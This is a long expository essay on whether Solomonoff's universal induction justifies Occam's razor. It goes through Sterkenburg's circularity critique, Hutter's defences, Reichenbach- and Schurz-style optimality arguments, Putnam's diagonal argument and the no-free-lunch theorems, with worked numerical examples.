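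Rathmanner and Hutter accept the usual response, that the sock does support the law, but only by a negligible amount. They compare the case to a bucket of blocks, 1 per cent of them square and 99 per cent triangular. Someone testing whether all the square blocks are red learns much more from a red square block than from another blue triangular one. Ravens are similarly rare among all objects.

To apply Solomonoff's method, Rathmanner and Hutter sort objects into four kinds according to whether they are ravens and whether they are black. The law that all ravens are black sets the proportion of non-black ravens to exactly zero. Since zero has a very short description, the law receives a positive weight, and its probability approaches one as evidence accumulates. But the raven paradox is about how much a single raven or sock should count as evidence, and Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that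 nobody had proved the universal prior gets this right, though they expect that it does.

Seeing a black raven can lower the probability that all ravens are black. The statistician I. J. Good imagined two possible worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world. Someone who thought the two worlds equally likely, then picked a black raven, should be only about 9 per cent confident that all ravens are black.

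### New theories and new categories

Bayesians also have trouble with evidence that is older than the theory it supports. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. It is unclear what prior probability a Bayesian should give a theory that nobody had thought of when the evidence came in. For Hutter, the theory's weight depends only on the length of its description, so it doesn't matter when anyone thought of it. A theory that merely has the data written into it gets a low weight, because its description is at least as long as the shortest description of the data. This solution works only in principle, because nobody can calculate the weights.

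Laplace's rule also depends on how we classify the data. After ten black ravens, the probability that the next one is black is 11/12 if we record only "black" and "not black". If we divide "not black" into "white" and "coloured", the probability falls to 11/13, although we have learned nothing new about black ravens. Hutter proves that the universal prior's weights change by at most a constant factor under such regroupings if a short program can translate between the classifications.

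*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) is more cautious about these successes. It calls Solomonoff's model a promising solution to the problem of induction but lists universal laws, old evidence and Goodman's riddle as open problems.

### Why defenders consider computability a mild assumption

The second premise of the two-step argument covers only computable sources. Hutter considers this enough because finding a non-computable physical system would, he says, overturn the Church-Turing thesis. This version of the thesis is stronger than the one about calculations a person could carry out. Rathmanner and Hutter add that scientific models consist of precise rules, which a program can follow. Quantum mechanics seems to involve true randomness, but a machine with a source of random digits can reproduce it.

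They also have a reply if the assumption is false. Suppose a coin's bias is a non-computable number. Laplace's rule still converges to the bias, and the rule is a short program. By dominance, the universal prior's total surprise exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the length of this program, up to a constant. If this bound is 100 bits, the excess over a million tosses averages at most 0.0001 bits per toss. A similar bound holds for any computable predictor, so the universal prior does well wherever some computable predictor does. If no computable predictor does well, the reply gives no guarantee.

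### What the defenders concede

Hutter lists three problems: predictions from short sequences, the dependence on the universal machine with the constants it brings, and incomputability.

For any short sequence and any continuation, one can choose a universal machine that predicts that continuation. One remedy is to put all of our scientific knowledge in front of the data, which makes the sequence so long that reasonable machines should roughly agree. Another, from Rathmanner and Hutter, is to restrict the choice to "natural" machines, which do not make complicated strings look simple. They admit that they have no rigorous definition of "natural". One possible test is whether a short program can translate between the machine and an agreed reference machine, but no such reference exists, and choosing the most natural one would be circular. Solomonoff long thought the dependence on the machine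 a serious flaw. According to Sterkenburg, he later accepted the choice as an unavoidable, subjective way of putting prior information into the method.

Solomonoff's method is incomputable, but in 1997 he described it as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. No computer can do that, but in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion with a limited search. The comparison is imperfect, because a complete search of chess is finite, whereas no amount of computing time would yield the exact universal prior. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the existing approximations to Solomonoff's method are infeasible, fairly crude or limited.

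## The case that the justification is circular

The two-step argument connects a preference for compressible data with a proof of reliability. The connection is informative only if the two are different, and Sterkenburg argued in 2016 that they are not. He restated both steps in terms of Bayesian mixtures, relying on a theorem that Hutter helped to prove. Restated this way, the argument becomes the claim that a predictor that assumes a certain kind of source is reliable if the source is of that kind.

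### Two definitions of the same priors

One can construct a universal prior by feeding random digits to a universal machine, or by giving every semicomputable semimeasure a positive weight and adding up the weighted probabilities. Researchers had long known that the two kinds of prior differ by at most a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two constructions yield exactly the same set of priors when the weights are semicomputable. Sterkenburg calls this result and his extension of it the representation theorem.

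As before, we turn a machine into a mixture by grouping its programs by the machine codes they begin with. The mixture covers every semicomputable semimeasure only if each one comes from some machine. Levin showed how to build such a machine by approximating the semimeasure from below. Whenever the approximation for a sequence x rises, the construction assigns more unused input strings to x, so that the chance of a random input producing x matches the new value.

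To turn a mixture into a machine, we need codes whose probabilities match the hypotheses' weights, even when those weights are not powers of one half. Suppose hypotheses A, B and C have weights 5/8, 1/4 and 1/8. Since 5/8 is 1/2 plus 1/8, we can give A two codes, 0 and 110, and give 10 to B and 111 to C. A random input then begins with one of A's codes with probability 5/8. A machine that reads a code and runs the corresponding hypothesis on the rest of its input reproduces the mixture exactly. With infinitely many hypotheses, whose weights we can only approximate from below, the machine assigns more codes as the approximations rise. An extension of Kraft's inequality ensures that the codes never run out.

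Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, found and fixed a gap in this half of the proof. The new machine can reproduce every semimeasure on the list, but a universal machine must be able to imitate every machine, and different machines can produce the same semimeasure. He fixes this by using an existing universal machine to produce its own semimeasure on the list. The mixture stays the same, and the new machine can imitate all the others through that universal machine.

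He also proved that computable weights are enough. Each hypothesis first receives a computable weight no larger than its original one. The leftover weights define another mixture, which can receive the total leftover weight because it is a semicomputable semimeasure and so is already on the list.

The equality holds for mixtures over all semicomputable semimeasures. It fails for mixtures over only the computable measures, because these are full measures, while a universal prior always loses some probability to programs that stop. Wood and colleagues also exclude the empty sequence, to which a universal prior gives probability 1 and a mixture slightly less. This exception can affect only the prediction of the first digit.

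### The argument translated

Following the philosophers Colin Howson and Jan-Willem Romeijn, Sterkenburg locates a Bayesian's inductive assumption in the prior weights. The hypotheses with positive weight represent the patterns that the predictor may extend into the future, and a weight of zero excludes a pattern from the start. By the representation theorem, Solomonoff's predictors are those that allow for every semicomputable source and no others. The phrase "essentially every case" in the original argument also meant every semicomputable source. The argument therefore becomes:

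1. Solomonoff's predictors assume a semicomputable source.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable if the source is semicomputable.
3. Therefore, predictors that assume a semicomputable source are reliable if the source is semicomputable.

The convergence theorem applies to sources that are full measures, and a full measure is semicomputable only if it is computable. So in practice, the theorem requires the data to come from a computable process.

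Sterkenburg concludes that "we got out what we put in, after all". The same reasoning looks much less impressive with a smaller class. Suppose a forecaster gives positive weight to every sequence that repeats some finite block forever, and to nothing else. Her predictions will converge if the source repeats a block. Nobody would take this as evidence that a preference for repetition leads to the truth in general.

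One might object that assuming a semicomputable source does not mean assuming a simple world, since the class includes sources whose shortest descriptions take a billion bits. Sterkenburg's position leaves the defender with a dilemma. If semicomputability is a kind of simplicity, the proof assumes that the world has it, which a justification of the razor must not do. If it is not, the proof has nothing to do with simplicity. He allows that any inductive assumption could be called a preference for simplicity because it narrows the possibilities, but that sense of the word is too weak to support Occam's razor.

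### Replacing the coin

In the usual definition, short programs get more weight because a fair coin supplies the machine's input. Sterkenburg proved that the fair coin can be replaced by any computable measure that is continuous, meaning that it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Across all universal machines, the new measure yields the same set of priors as the fair coin.

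Suppose the input bits come from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.9. The eight-bit program 11111111 then has a probability of about 0.43, while the three-bit program 000 has a probability of 0.001. The longer program is about 430 times as probable, so a program's length no longer determines its weight.

A trick of John von Neumann's shows how such a coin can still produce the original priors. We toss the coin in pairs, write 1 for the pair 10 and 0 for the pair 01, and ignore the pairs 11 and 00. Since 10 and 01 each have probability 0.09, the digits we write are those of a fair coin. If we put this procedure in front of a universal machine, we get a new machine that has exactly the same prior with biased tosses as the original had with fair ones. Sterkenburg's general proof also shows that the new machine is universal.

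The theorem requires the new measure to be continuous. This excludes a coin that always lands on 1, which supplies only one possible input, so a machine can produce only one output from it. The measure must also give positive probability to the code of every machine, or some hypotheses would drop out of the mixture.

Solomonoff presented his definition as an instance of indifference, because programs of equal length are equally probable, and of Occam's razor, because shorter programs are more probable. Both descriptions depend on using a fair coin to generate the programs. Sterkenburg infers that they reflect one way of writing the definition rather than a property of the priors. If so, the derivation from indifference between programs is also much weaker.

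This inference is questionable, because an object can have a property that some descriptions of it leave out. For example, we can specify a circle by three points on its edge without mentioning its centre. A defender could likewise say that the priors do favour short programs, whether or not we define them that way.

The more serious difficulty is that every prior favours short descriptions in some language, since we can describe any outcome of probability q in about log(1/q) bits. Even someone who expects 0s after ten 1s favours short descriptions in this sense. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) defend Solomonoff's method in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, but they grant this point, writing that "simplicity" appears to be a catch-all term for any preference one might have.

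Sterkenburg makes a similar objection to Hutter's argument that the weights 2^(−K) are optimal. The mixture with those weights is itself one of the semicomputable semimeasures, so every universal prior already gives it some weight. If that weight is 1/1024, dividing it among the mixture's components gives each hypothesis a weight of at least 2^(−K)/1024 without changing the predictions. The limit on total surprise is then at most ten bits above K for every hypothesis. Every universal prior therefore has the supposedly optimal weights up to a constant factor, and Sterkenburg calls the optimality "meaningless". That is too strong if the constant is large, but the argument shows that optimality in this sense cannot single out one universal prior.

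### Universality or simplicity

In his 2026 restatement, Sterkenburg emphasizes circularity less and asks what the preference for simplicity contributes. The theorems derive the method's reliability from dominance, and a mixture dominates every semicomputable hypothesis because it includes them all. This holds whether we describe the prior in terms of short programs, biased coins or Bayesian weights. On this account, the method succeeds because it is universal, and Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to the explanation. Wood and colleagues leave open whether any properties of Solomonoff's priors besides dominance are beneficial.

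We can test this explanation by separating the two features. The invented machine with five kinds of program is not universal, but it weights programs by length in the usual way. If the data are an endless string of 0s, only its copying program fits after the first digit, and that program gives every later digit a probability of one half. The machine therefore never comes to predict one of the simplest sequences, even though it favours short programs as strongly as any universal machine does. The consistency theorem also holds for any positive weights on the full class, whether or not they were chosen to favour short programs.

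Some predictors dominate every semicomputable semimeasure without being universal priors in Solomonoff's sense. A universal prior loses some probability at every step, but Wood and colleagues adjust a dominant prior so that it loses none at the first digit. The adjusted prior still dominates every hypothesis, with half the original fraction, but no universal machine generates it. Sterkenburg uses such predictors to argue that reliability does not require Solomonoff's kind of simplicity bias. This is weak evidence, though, because the adjusted prior makes the same predictions as the original from the third digit onwards.

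Defenders can reply that program length affects how strongly the prior dominates each hypothesis. According to *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, the prior gives any data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, where K is the length of the hypothesis's shortest description. A shorter description lowers the limit on the total surprise, so a preference for short programs may help explain why the method learns some sources quickly. But this supports the epistemic razor only if those are the sources we are likely to meet, which is an assumption about the world.

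### Is a weak condition enough?

The charge of circularity can be too broad. A valid proof never yields more than its premises contain, so one could call any proof that a method works circular. Sterkenburg acknowledges this and quotes the statistician Sandy Zabell, who says that mathematics can still "translate certain assumptions into others more palatable". A justification should therefore be judged by whether its premises are easier to accept than its conclusion.

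Zabell was discussing exchangeable predictors, which give the same probability to all sequences with the same numbers of 0s and 1s. Laplace's rule, for example, gives a probability of 1/20 to each of 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that the exchangeable predictors are exactly the mixtures over coins of fixed but unknown bias. He valued the result because it let him replace talk of an unknown objective chance with a judgement of symmetry, namely that the order of the outcomes does not matter.

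Sterkenburg points out that one can also read this equivalence in the other direction. Anyone who uses an exchangeable predictor assumes that the data behave like tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, which is why Laplace's rule never learns to predict an alternating sequence. He reads the representation theorem the same way, as showing which sources Solomonoff's predictors allow for.

An equivalence does not by itself favour either reading. De Finetti's reading is attractive because we can often judge whether order matters without thinking about mixtures of coins. A doctor, for example, may have good reason to think that the order in which patients arrived is irrelevant to whether they recover. For the representation theorem to support Occam's razor in a similar way, we would have to be able to recognise and value compressibility without assuming that the source is semicomputable. That is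 harder to establish, because which finite sequences count as compressible depends on the machine.

The reliability result is still valuable if we accept its condition, which *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) states. It is much easier to believe that some computable process generates the data than to believe, without a proof, that one fixed method will eventually predict all such processes well. The forecaster who allows only for repeating blocks has to assume far more about the data.

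Levin identified a precise sense in which assuming that the data are typical of the universal prior is the weakest assumption of its kind. By dominance, any semicomputable hypothesis gives an event at most a constant times the probability that the universal prior gives it, where the constant depends on the hypothesis. So if the universal prior makes an event extremely improbable, each of these hypotheses does too, up to that constant.

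A weak condition, however, supports the method as a whole, not its preference for simplicity. Even if we grant that the world is computable, predictors that give the same hypotheses any other positive weights would also converge. Sterkenburg argues that this problem would remain even if someone showed that semicomputability is the best definition of simplicity, because Bayesian consistency holds for any countable class. The circularity is therefore a smaller problem for the argument for the razor than the fact that the convergence proof never uses simplicity.

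### What defenders can reply

Sterkenburg suggests that defenders could try to save the argument by showing that compressibility is a natural notion of simplicity, and not just a restatement of the assumption of a semicomputable source. He sketches how. A description is useless unless some procedure can decode it, and by the Church-Turing thesis, a universal machine can carry out any such procedure. If a sequence has a 40-bit description in some language, and the code for that language's decoder takes 300 bits, the sequence has a description of at most 340 bits on the universal machine. A universal machine can therefore exploit every regularity that any workable language can, adding at most the length of that language's decoder to each description.

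He grants that this has some intuitive appeal, but objects that a short description, in the sense relevant to the universal prior, is just a high prior probability on a logarithmic scale. It measures only how well the semicomputable hypotheses fit the data. The constant term also depends on the machine, and for a single finite sequence it can be made arbitrarily large.

Ebtekar and colleagues have a more promising reply: any method of learning would fail Sterkenburg's test. They illustrate the no-free-lunch theorems with functions that assign one of 19 values to each of 19 inputs. Suppose we know that such a function gives 4 for the input 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations. Exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible value for the input 0, so the data alone provide no reason to guess 0.

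Past experience with similar problems does not help. Even if the output equalled the input in all of the many problems we have solved, we still have to predict the function in the next one. We can treat the whole series as one large function that assigns a solution to each problem, and the same count applies to it. Evolution faces the same difficulty. In a toy population that embodies all possible functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive the first three tests do no better than chance on the fourth. Learning therefore has to start with a bias that does not come from the data.

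On this view, Solomonoff's guarantee depends on an assumption, but that is not a special defect of his method. Sterkenburg accepts the premise and begins his 2026 chapter from the common Bayesian position that evidence can justify a prediction only relative to a prior, and that nothing justifies the prior in an absolute sense. He therefore advises asking which assumptions suit which kinds of data. Ebtekar and colleagues also accept the premise, but they think some starting points are easier to defend than others, and they argue for a version of Solomonoff's.

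Their reply defends the method against the complaint that it assumes something, but it gives up the stronger claim that the convergence theorem justifies a preference for simplicity without an inductive assumption. The other way to keep the theorem's mathematics is to apply the computability condition to rival predictors instead of the world. The thesis *The Foundations of Solomonoff Prediction* argues that computability is then hardly a constraint, because a prediction method that nobody could carry out barely counts as a rival.

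## The case for optimality among predictors

Calling a method optimal means only that it will do almost as well as any rival in a stated pool, whatever the data are. Sterkenburg points out that the proof behind Li and Vitányi's phrase "almost always the best strategy" concerns reliability, although the phrase sounds like a claim of optimality. The argument for optimality goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who tried in the 1930s to defend induction without first showing that it leads to the truth.

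### Reichenbach's vindication of induction

Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction reliable without assuming something about nature. He tried instead to prove that induction succeeds if any method does. His version of induction, the straight rule, estimates the long-run proportion of 1s by the proportion observed so far. If this proportion settles down to a limit, the straight rule's estimates converge to that limit. If it doesn't, there is no limit for any method to find, so we lose nothing by using the straight rule.

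In *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, Sterkenburg reviews several objections to this argument, including that too many rules pass the test. For example, a rule that estimates zero for the first million rounds and then follows the straight rule also converges to the limit if there is one, so the argument would justify any prediction about the next digit.

A more damaging objection is that some sequences are predictable even though their proportion of 1s never settles to a limit. Suppose a sequence alternates blocks of 0s and 1s, each block twice as long as the last: 0, 11, 0000, 11111111 and so on. The proportion of 1s keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, yet anyone who notices the doubling can predict every digit. A clairvoyant, if there were one, could predict every digit of any sequence.

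Reichenbach replied that someone using his method would notice a successful clairvoyant, because the straight rule, applied to the clairvoyant's record, predicts that the successes will continue. But he never worked out this reply in detail, and it is hard to see how one rule could extrapolate both the events and the records of other methods when the resulting predictions conflict.

### Schurz's meta-induction

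In *In Search for Optimal Methods*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2023) distinguishes object-induction, which projects past events into the future, from meta-induction, which combines the predictions of all available methods and gives more weight to those with better records. If a clairvoyant kept predicting correctly, a meta-inductivist would soon follow the clairvoyant's predictions.

The simplest kind of meta-induction copies whichever method has the best record so far, and it can fail badly. Suppose the only methods are "always 0" and "always 1", and the forecaster must name one digit each round. If the next digit is always the one the forecaster did not name, the forecaster is wrong every time, while one of the two methods is right at least half the time. The same happens however the forecaster chooses between the methods. The remedy is to let the forecaster give probabilities and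 average the methods' predictions.

Sterkenburg thinks Reichenbach's kind of justification has epistemic merit, though philosophers often call it merely pragmatic. His reason is that it guarantees accurate prediction wherever accurate prediction is possible. An argument for optimality could therefore bear on the epistemic razor, provided it favours simplicity at all.

### The mixture as an aggregator

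The Bayesian mixture already hedges in this way. Each hypothesis μᵢ gives a probability for the next digit, so we can treat it as a predictor pᵢ. The mixture's probability that the digit b follows x is then a weighted average:

p(b | x) = Σ wᵢ(x) pᵢ(b | x)

Here wᵢ(x) is the weight of predictor i after the data x. The weights still follow Bayes' rule, but they determine only how much each predictor counts in the average. They no longer have to express anyone's belief that a hypothesis is true.

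If we measure loss by total surprise, also called log loss, dominance limits the mixture's regret against predictor i:

log(1/ξ(x)) − log(1/μᵢ(x)) = log(μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ −log w(i)

Here w(i) is predictor i's initial weight. Unlike the 1978 theorem, this regret bound does not assume a true source. It holds for every sequence, including those that no computer could generate and those that an opponent chooses to make the forecaster predict badly.

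For example, take three predictors, each with a starting weight of one third. The optimist always gives a 1 probability 3/4, the pessimist 1/4, and the neutral predictor 1/2. The mixture's regret against each of them never exceeds log 3, or about 1.58 bits. Suppose the digits are 11011110.

| Digits so far | Optimist's weight | Neutral weight | Pessimist's weight | Mixture's probability of a 1 next |
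|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 58% |
| 11 | 64% | 29% | 7% | 64% |
| 110 | 45% | 40% | 15% | 58% |
| 11011 | 70% | 28% | 3% | 67% |
| 11011110 | 73% | 26% | 1% | 68% |

After these eight digits, the optimist's total loss is 6.49 bits, the neutral predictor's is 8 and the pessimist's is 12.83. The mixture's total loss is 7.63 bits, 1.14 more than the optimist's.

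Now suppose that the next eight digits are all 0s. The optimist ends with a loss of 22.49 bits, and the neutral predictor is now the best of the three, with a loss of 16. The mixture had most of its weight on the optimist before these digits, yet its loss is 16.65 bits, only 0.65 more than the neutral predictor's.

If the digits alternate forever instead, the neutral predictor is the best in the pool, and it loses one bit per digit, the same as blind guessing. The mixture loses about as much. Its regret stays below 1.58 bits, so it is still optimal in this pool, but a predictor that followed the alternating pattern would lose nothing. Optimality therefore guarantees a low loss only if some predictor in the pool has a low loss.

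Low regret is also a slightly weaker guarantee than one might hope for. Sterkenburg notes that the mixture does not always converge to the right digits when some predictor in the pool does. For example, a predictor that gives the true digit a probability of 1 − 1/n in round n, from the second round on, converges, but its total loss grows without limit. The bound therefore allows the mixture to keep making occasional large errors.

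### What Schurz's theorems add

Schurz works mainly with finite pools but covers more ways of scoring predictions. His central theorem applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that is convex, which means that averaging several predictions never costs more than the average of their losses. The distance between the predicted probability and the outcome is one example. With m methods in the pool and n rounds played, the best method's average score exceeds the meta-inductivist's by at most

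1.77 √(ln m / n)

For ten methods this is 0.085 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0085 after 100,000. The gap in average score shrinks toward zero, although the bound on the total regret rises from about 85 to about 850. Under log loss, ten equally weighted methods limit the total regret to 3.3 bits however long the game lasts. Squared error also allows a constant limit. Sterkenburg reports that nobody can improve on a rate of √(ln m / n) for convex bounded losses in general.

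These theorems supply the a priori step of Schurz's answer to Hume, since they assume nothing about the future. The a posteriori step is the observation that object-induction has so far predicted better than its non-inductive rivals, such as guessing or consulting clairvoyants. A meta-inductivist should therefore favour object-induction. Schurz argues that this avoids Hume's circle, because past success counts as a reason only once the theorems have justified meta-induction.

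Sterkenburg takes object-induction to mean scientific method in general and finds that the argument largely succeeds, with qualifications. First, science must have been much more successful than its rivals. If science had 10 per cent of the weight and ninety rivals had 1 per cent each, the rivals could still outvote it whenever they agreed. Second, the argument justifies relying on science only for now, because future changes in the track records could shift the weight elsewhere. Schurz's *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024) responds to this second qualification.

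A further difficulty is that the pool grows as people invent new methods. In a follow-up paper, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that Schurz needs a kind of optimality that holds for a growing pool. Schurz has a theorem for such pools if the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. This is a mild restriction, but the guarantee still covers only the methods that have joined the pool.

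Solomonoff's approach appears to remove this difficulty by including every computable predictor from the start. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the method as a mixture of infinitely many "experts", at least one of which does well in any given computable environment. The optimality reading requires only the predictors to be computable, not the environment. If the mixture does at most slightly worse than each of these predictors, it seems to succeed whenever success is possible, as Reichenbach wanted.

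### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam published the main objection in 1963, as an argument against Carnap. Sterkenburg traces how it applies to Solomonoff induction in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Putnam required a universal method of induction to eventually pick up any computable pattern, since human scientists could do so, and to be computable itself, since otherwise no one could follow it.

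No method meets both requirements. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it predicts badly. In each round, we compute the probability the predictor assigns to the next digit being 1, then write 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so some other computable predictor assigns probability 1 to every digit and loses nothing. The original predictor never assigns the correct digit a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit per round, and its regret after n rounds is at least n bits.

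Laplace's rule starts by giving 1 a probability of one half, so we write 1. The rule then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so we write 0. That brings the probability back to one half, and we write 1 again. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is thus the alternating pattern 101010.... It also defeats the mixture of the optimist, the pessimist and the neutral predictor.

Adding a predictor for the alternating pattern to the pool would solve that problem, but the enlarged mixture is still computable, so the same construction yields a new sequence that defeats it. The same happens after every later addition. The mixture over all computable predictors does have bounded regret against each of them, so it is not computable. This supposedly optimal method is therefore not a possible method if only computable methods are possible.

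Carnap would have resisted the first requirement. Putnam's example was the law that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap answered that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws of finite span, in which the probability of each digit depends on a fixed number of digits just before it. This restriction makes optimality achievable, because a program can list all such laws with rational probabilities, and a suitably weighted mixture over the list is computable. But the mixture is not guaranteed to predict as well as someone who notices a pattern in the primes. Putnam insisted that existing inductive methods can discover the prime-number law, so an adequate formal account of induction must be able to discover it too.

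Putnam believed that scientists escape the diagonal argument because they propose theories. In his alternative, the hypothetico-deductive method, we always predict from the earliest proposed hypothesis that still fits the data. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, we eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that the method has no advantage over a Bayesian one. If a fixed program proposes the hypotheses, the whole procedure is computable, and the diagonal construction defeats it. If people propose them as they go along, a Bayesian can add the same hypotheses to a mixture.

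### Levin's escape and why it fails

Levin's semicomputable semimeasures appear to offer a way round the argument. They rely on a trick from the theory of computable functions. Suppose a program could list every computable function that gives an answer for each whole number. Calling them f₁, f₂ and so on, we could define a new function

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

This function would be computable but would differ from every function on the list, so no such list can exist. The contradiction disappears if we also allow functions whose programs run forever on some inputs. When fₙ(n) has no value, fₙ(n) + 1 has none either, so g can be on the list without contradiction. A program can list all of these partial functions, which is why universal machines exist.

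Semimeasures are similarly partial, and a program can list all the semicomputable ones. The universal prior is a mixture over this list, so it has bounded regret against every member, and it also belongs to the list. Both of Putnam's requirements seem to hold, with "semicomputable" in place of "computable".

However, a prediction is a ratio of two prior probabilities, and approximating both from below does not approximate their ratio from below. Suppose that, after ten 1s, we discover the invented machine's programs one at a time. If we find the copying program first, we estimate a 50 per cent chance that the next digit is 1. Finding the program that switches to zeros lowers the estimate to 0.8 per cent. The program for endless ones then raises it to 97 per cent, and the program that stops lowers it to 94 per cent.

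Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no procedure approaches the predictions steadily from below. Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof, which again builds a sequence to defeat the predictor.

Suppose there were such a procedure. Whenever the predictor gave a 1 a probability above one half, the procedure would eventually reveal it. We could then approximate, in parallel, the probability that another 1 follows each of the sequences 1, 11, 111 and so on. The predictor converges on endless ones, so one of these approximations must eventually pass one half. We write down that run of ones, followed by a 0. We then search in the same way for a further run of ones after which the predictor gives another 1 more than one half, and add that run and a 0. Such a run must exist, because a sequence that continues with ones forever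 is still computable. Repeating these steps produces a computable sequence in which, infinitely often, a 0 appears where the predictor gave a 1 more than one half. But Solomonoff's predictor converges on every computable sequence, so there can be no such procedure.

The predictions are only limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right value, but we never know how close the current guess is, or even whether the next one will be better. Leike and Hutter also examined two ways of turning the prior into a full measure. Solomonoff's rescaling leaves the predictions limit computable. If we instead remove the programs that stop printing, then for some universal machines the resulting probabilities are not even limit computable.

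We could relax the requirement further and let the pool contain all limit-computable predictors. Putnam's original construction then works again if the machine that builds the sequence has an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will halt. So a predictor that was optimal for this pool would have to lie outside it. Sterkenburg observes that the two constructions together rule out this approach at every higher level of computability.

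### What survives

These results do not affect the regret bound. They refute only the claim to have a usable method that is optimal among all usable methods. The aggregator is computable, and so usable, for a finite pool of computable predictors and for some infinite pools, such as Carnap's laws of finite span.

Solomonoff's defenders could respond that the universal prior is the best compromise between Putnam's two requirements, since it is nearly computable and covers slightly more than the computable predictors. Sterkenburg answers that it could equally be said to fail both. He also questions why we need semimeasures once we stop insisting on a usable method. A plain mixture over all computable measures has the same kind of bound against every computable predictor, and its probabilities add up to one.

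His criticism is strong against the claim that the universal prior vindicates induction in Reichenbach's sense. Reichenbach wanted to tell people what to do when they cannot know whether nature is uniform, and such advice is useless if nobody can follow it. A forecaster who approximates the universal prior and stops by a fixed rule is using a computable predictor, which Putnam's construction defeats. Schurz's narrower result is therefore better as advice.

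The regret bound supports including many predictors. Suppose we add a predictor to the pool with a weight of 1/1024 and scale down the other weights to make room. The limits on our regret against the old predictors rise by only about 0.0014 bits, and we never lose more than 10 bits against the new one. If the new predictor turns out to save a thousand bits over all the others, the gain from adding it far outweighs that small increase, and we don't need an opinion about how likely this is to justify including it.

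The bound gives no comparable support to simplicity. In a finite pool, equal weights give the strongest guarantee that holds uniformly against every member, so favoring the simpler predictors would weaken that guarantee. In an infinite pool, the weights cannot be equal, but the bound does not determine which predictors should get less. If "always 1" and "ten ones, then zeros" exchanged codes on the invented machine, their regret limits of 3 and 8 bits would also be exchanged.

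Unequal weights also bring back the objection that too many rules pass Reichenbach's test. We could give almost all of the weight to a predictor that is nearly certain of zeros for the first million rounds, and divide the tiny remainder among the other computable predictors. The mixture's regret against each of them would still have a fixed bound, but that bound could be millions of bits, and the mixture could keep predicting zeros through a very long run of ones. To rule out such a weighting, we need a reason to prefer some predictors to others before any of them has a record.

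## The case for simplicity relative to available information

Prior knowledge may give a forecaster a reason to prefer some predictors before any of them has a record. In *Algorithmic Probability*, Solomonoff (2009) describes how he came to see the choice of universal machine as a way to use such knowledge. He had tried to find an objective machine that would make the choice unnecessary, but when he thought he had found one, he realised he had no use for it, because a machine fixed in advance for every problem would have prevented him from using what he knew about a particular problem before the data arrived.

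He compares two physicians, one who diagnoses strictly by the textbook and one who also draws on long experience with patients. As a lawyer, he would rather defend the textbook diagnosis in court, but as a patient he would choose the experienced physician. Prior knowledge can likewise make predictions more accurate, especially when data are scarce, but it also makes them harder to defend as objective.

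Much of this knowledge enters a language through definitions. For example, if a programming language has a built-in command for prime numbers, Putnam's law about the objects in prime-numbered positions has a shorter program, and so a larger weight. Solomonoff adds that suitable changes to a language can express any prior. But *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026) quotes his recollection that a suitable definition can pack any string of data into a single bit, which he considered clearly inappropriate. We therefore need to know which definitions forecasters may use. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that they may use whatever they already have, and prove a theorem about what this guarantees.

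### Counting functions

They start from the no-free-lunch theorem, which they illustrate with 19 inputs and 19 outputs. In general, if an unknown function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and we have seen its outputs for m of them, then k^(n−m) functions fit the observations. For any unseen input, each possible output is given by k^(n−m−1) of these functions, so someone who weights them all equally learns nothing from the observations about that input's output.

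Testing hypotheses on fresh data does not help either. Suppose a statistician knows three of the 19 outputs, picks at random one of the functions that fit them, and checks it on two more inputs. It passes with probability 1/361. If she keeps picking until a function passes, that function still has only a one in 19 chance of being right on each of the 14 remaining inputs.

The same count applies to learning how to learn from a series of problems. With 19 inputs and outputs, about 2 × 10^24 functions could solve the next problem, and the record gives no reason to prefer any of them. So the past success of Occam's razor cannot ultimately justify it. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection to a 2024 paper by Micah Goldblum and others, which explains successful learning by the low complexity that real data sets share. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that real data sets share this property, but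 reply that we would still need a reason to expect the next data set to be similar.

Counting every function equally is not neutral, however, because it makes the output for one input irrelevant to all the others. Sterkenburg also notes that a precise no-free-lunch result depends on what counts as success, and that free lunches exist if we define success weakly enough. Low regret is one such definition. If all functions are equally common, nobody can expect to beat blind guessing on unseen inputs, so a blind guesser has no expected regret. A theorem can therefore guarantee low regret without contradicting the no-free-lunch result.

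### A line and a cubic

In the example, the output equals the input at 4, 8 and 11, and most people would guess that it always does. Ebtekar and colleagues compare this guess, a straight line, with the cubic

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where the arithmetic is modulo 19, so that numbers start again from 0 after 18, like the hours on a clock. The product is zero at the three observed inputs and nowhere else. The cubic therefore fits the data perfectly and disagrees with the line on all 16 other inputs.

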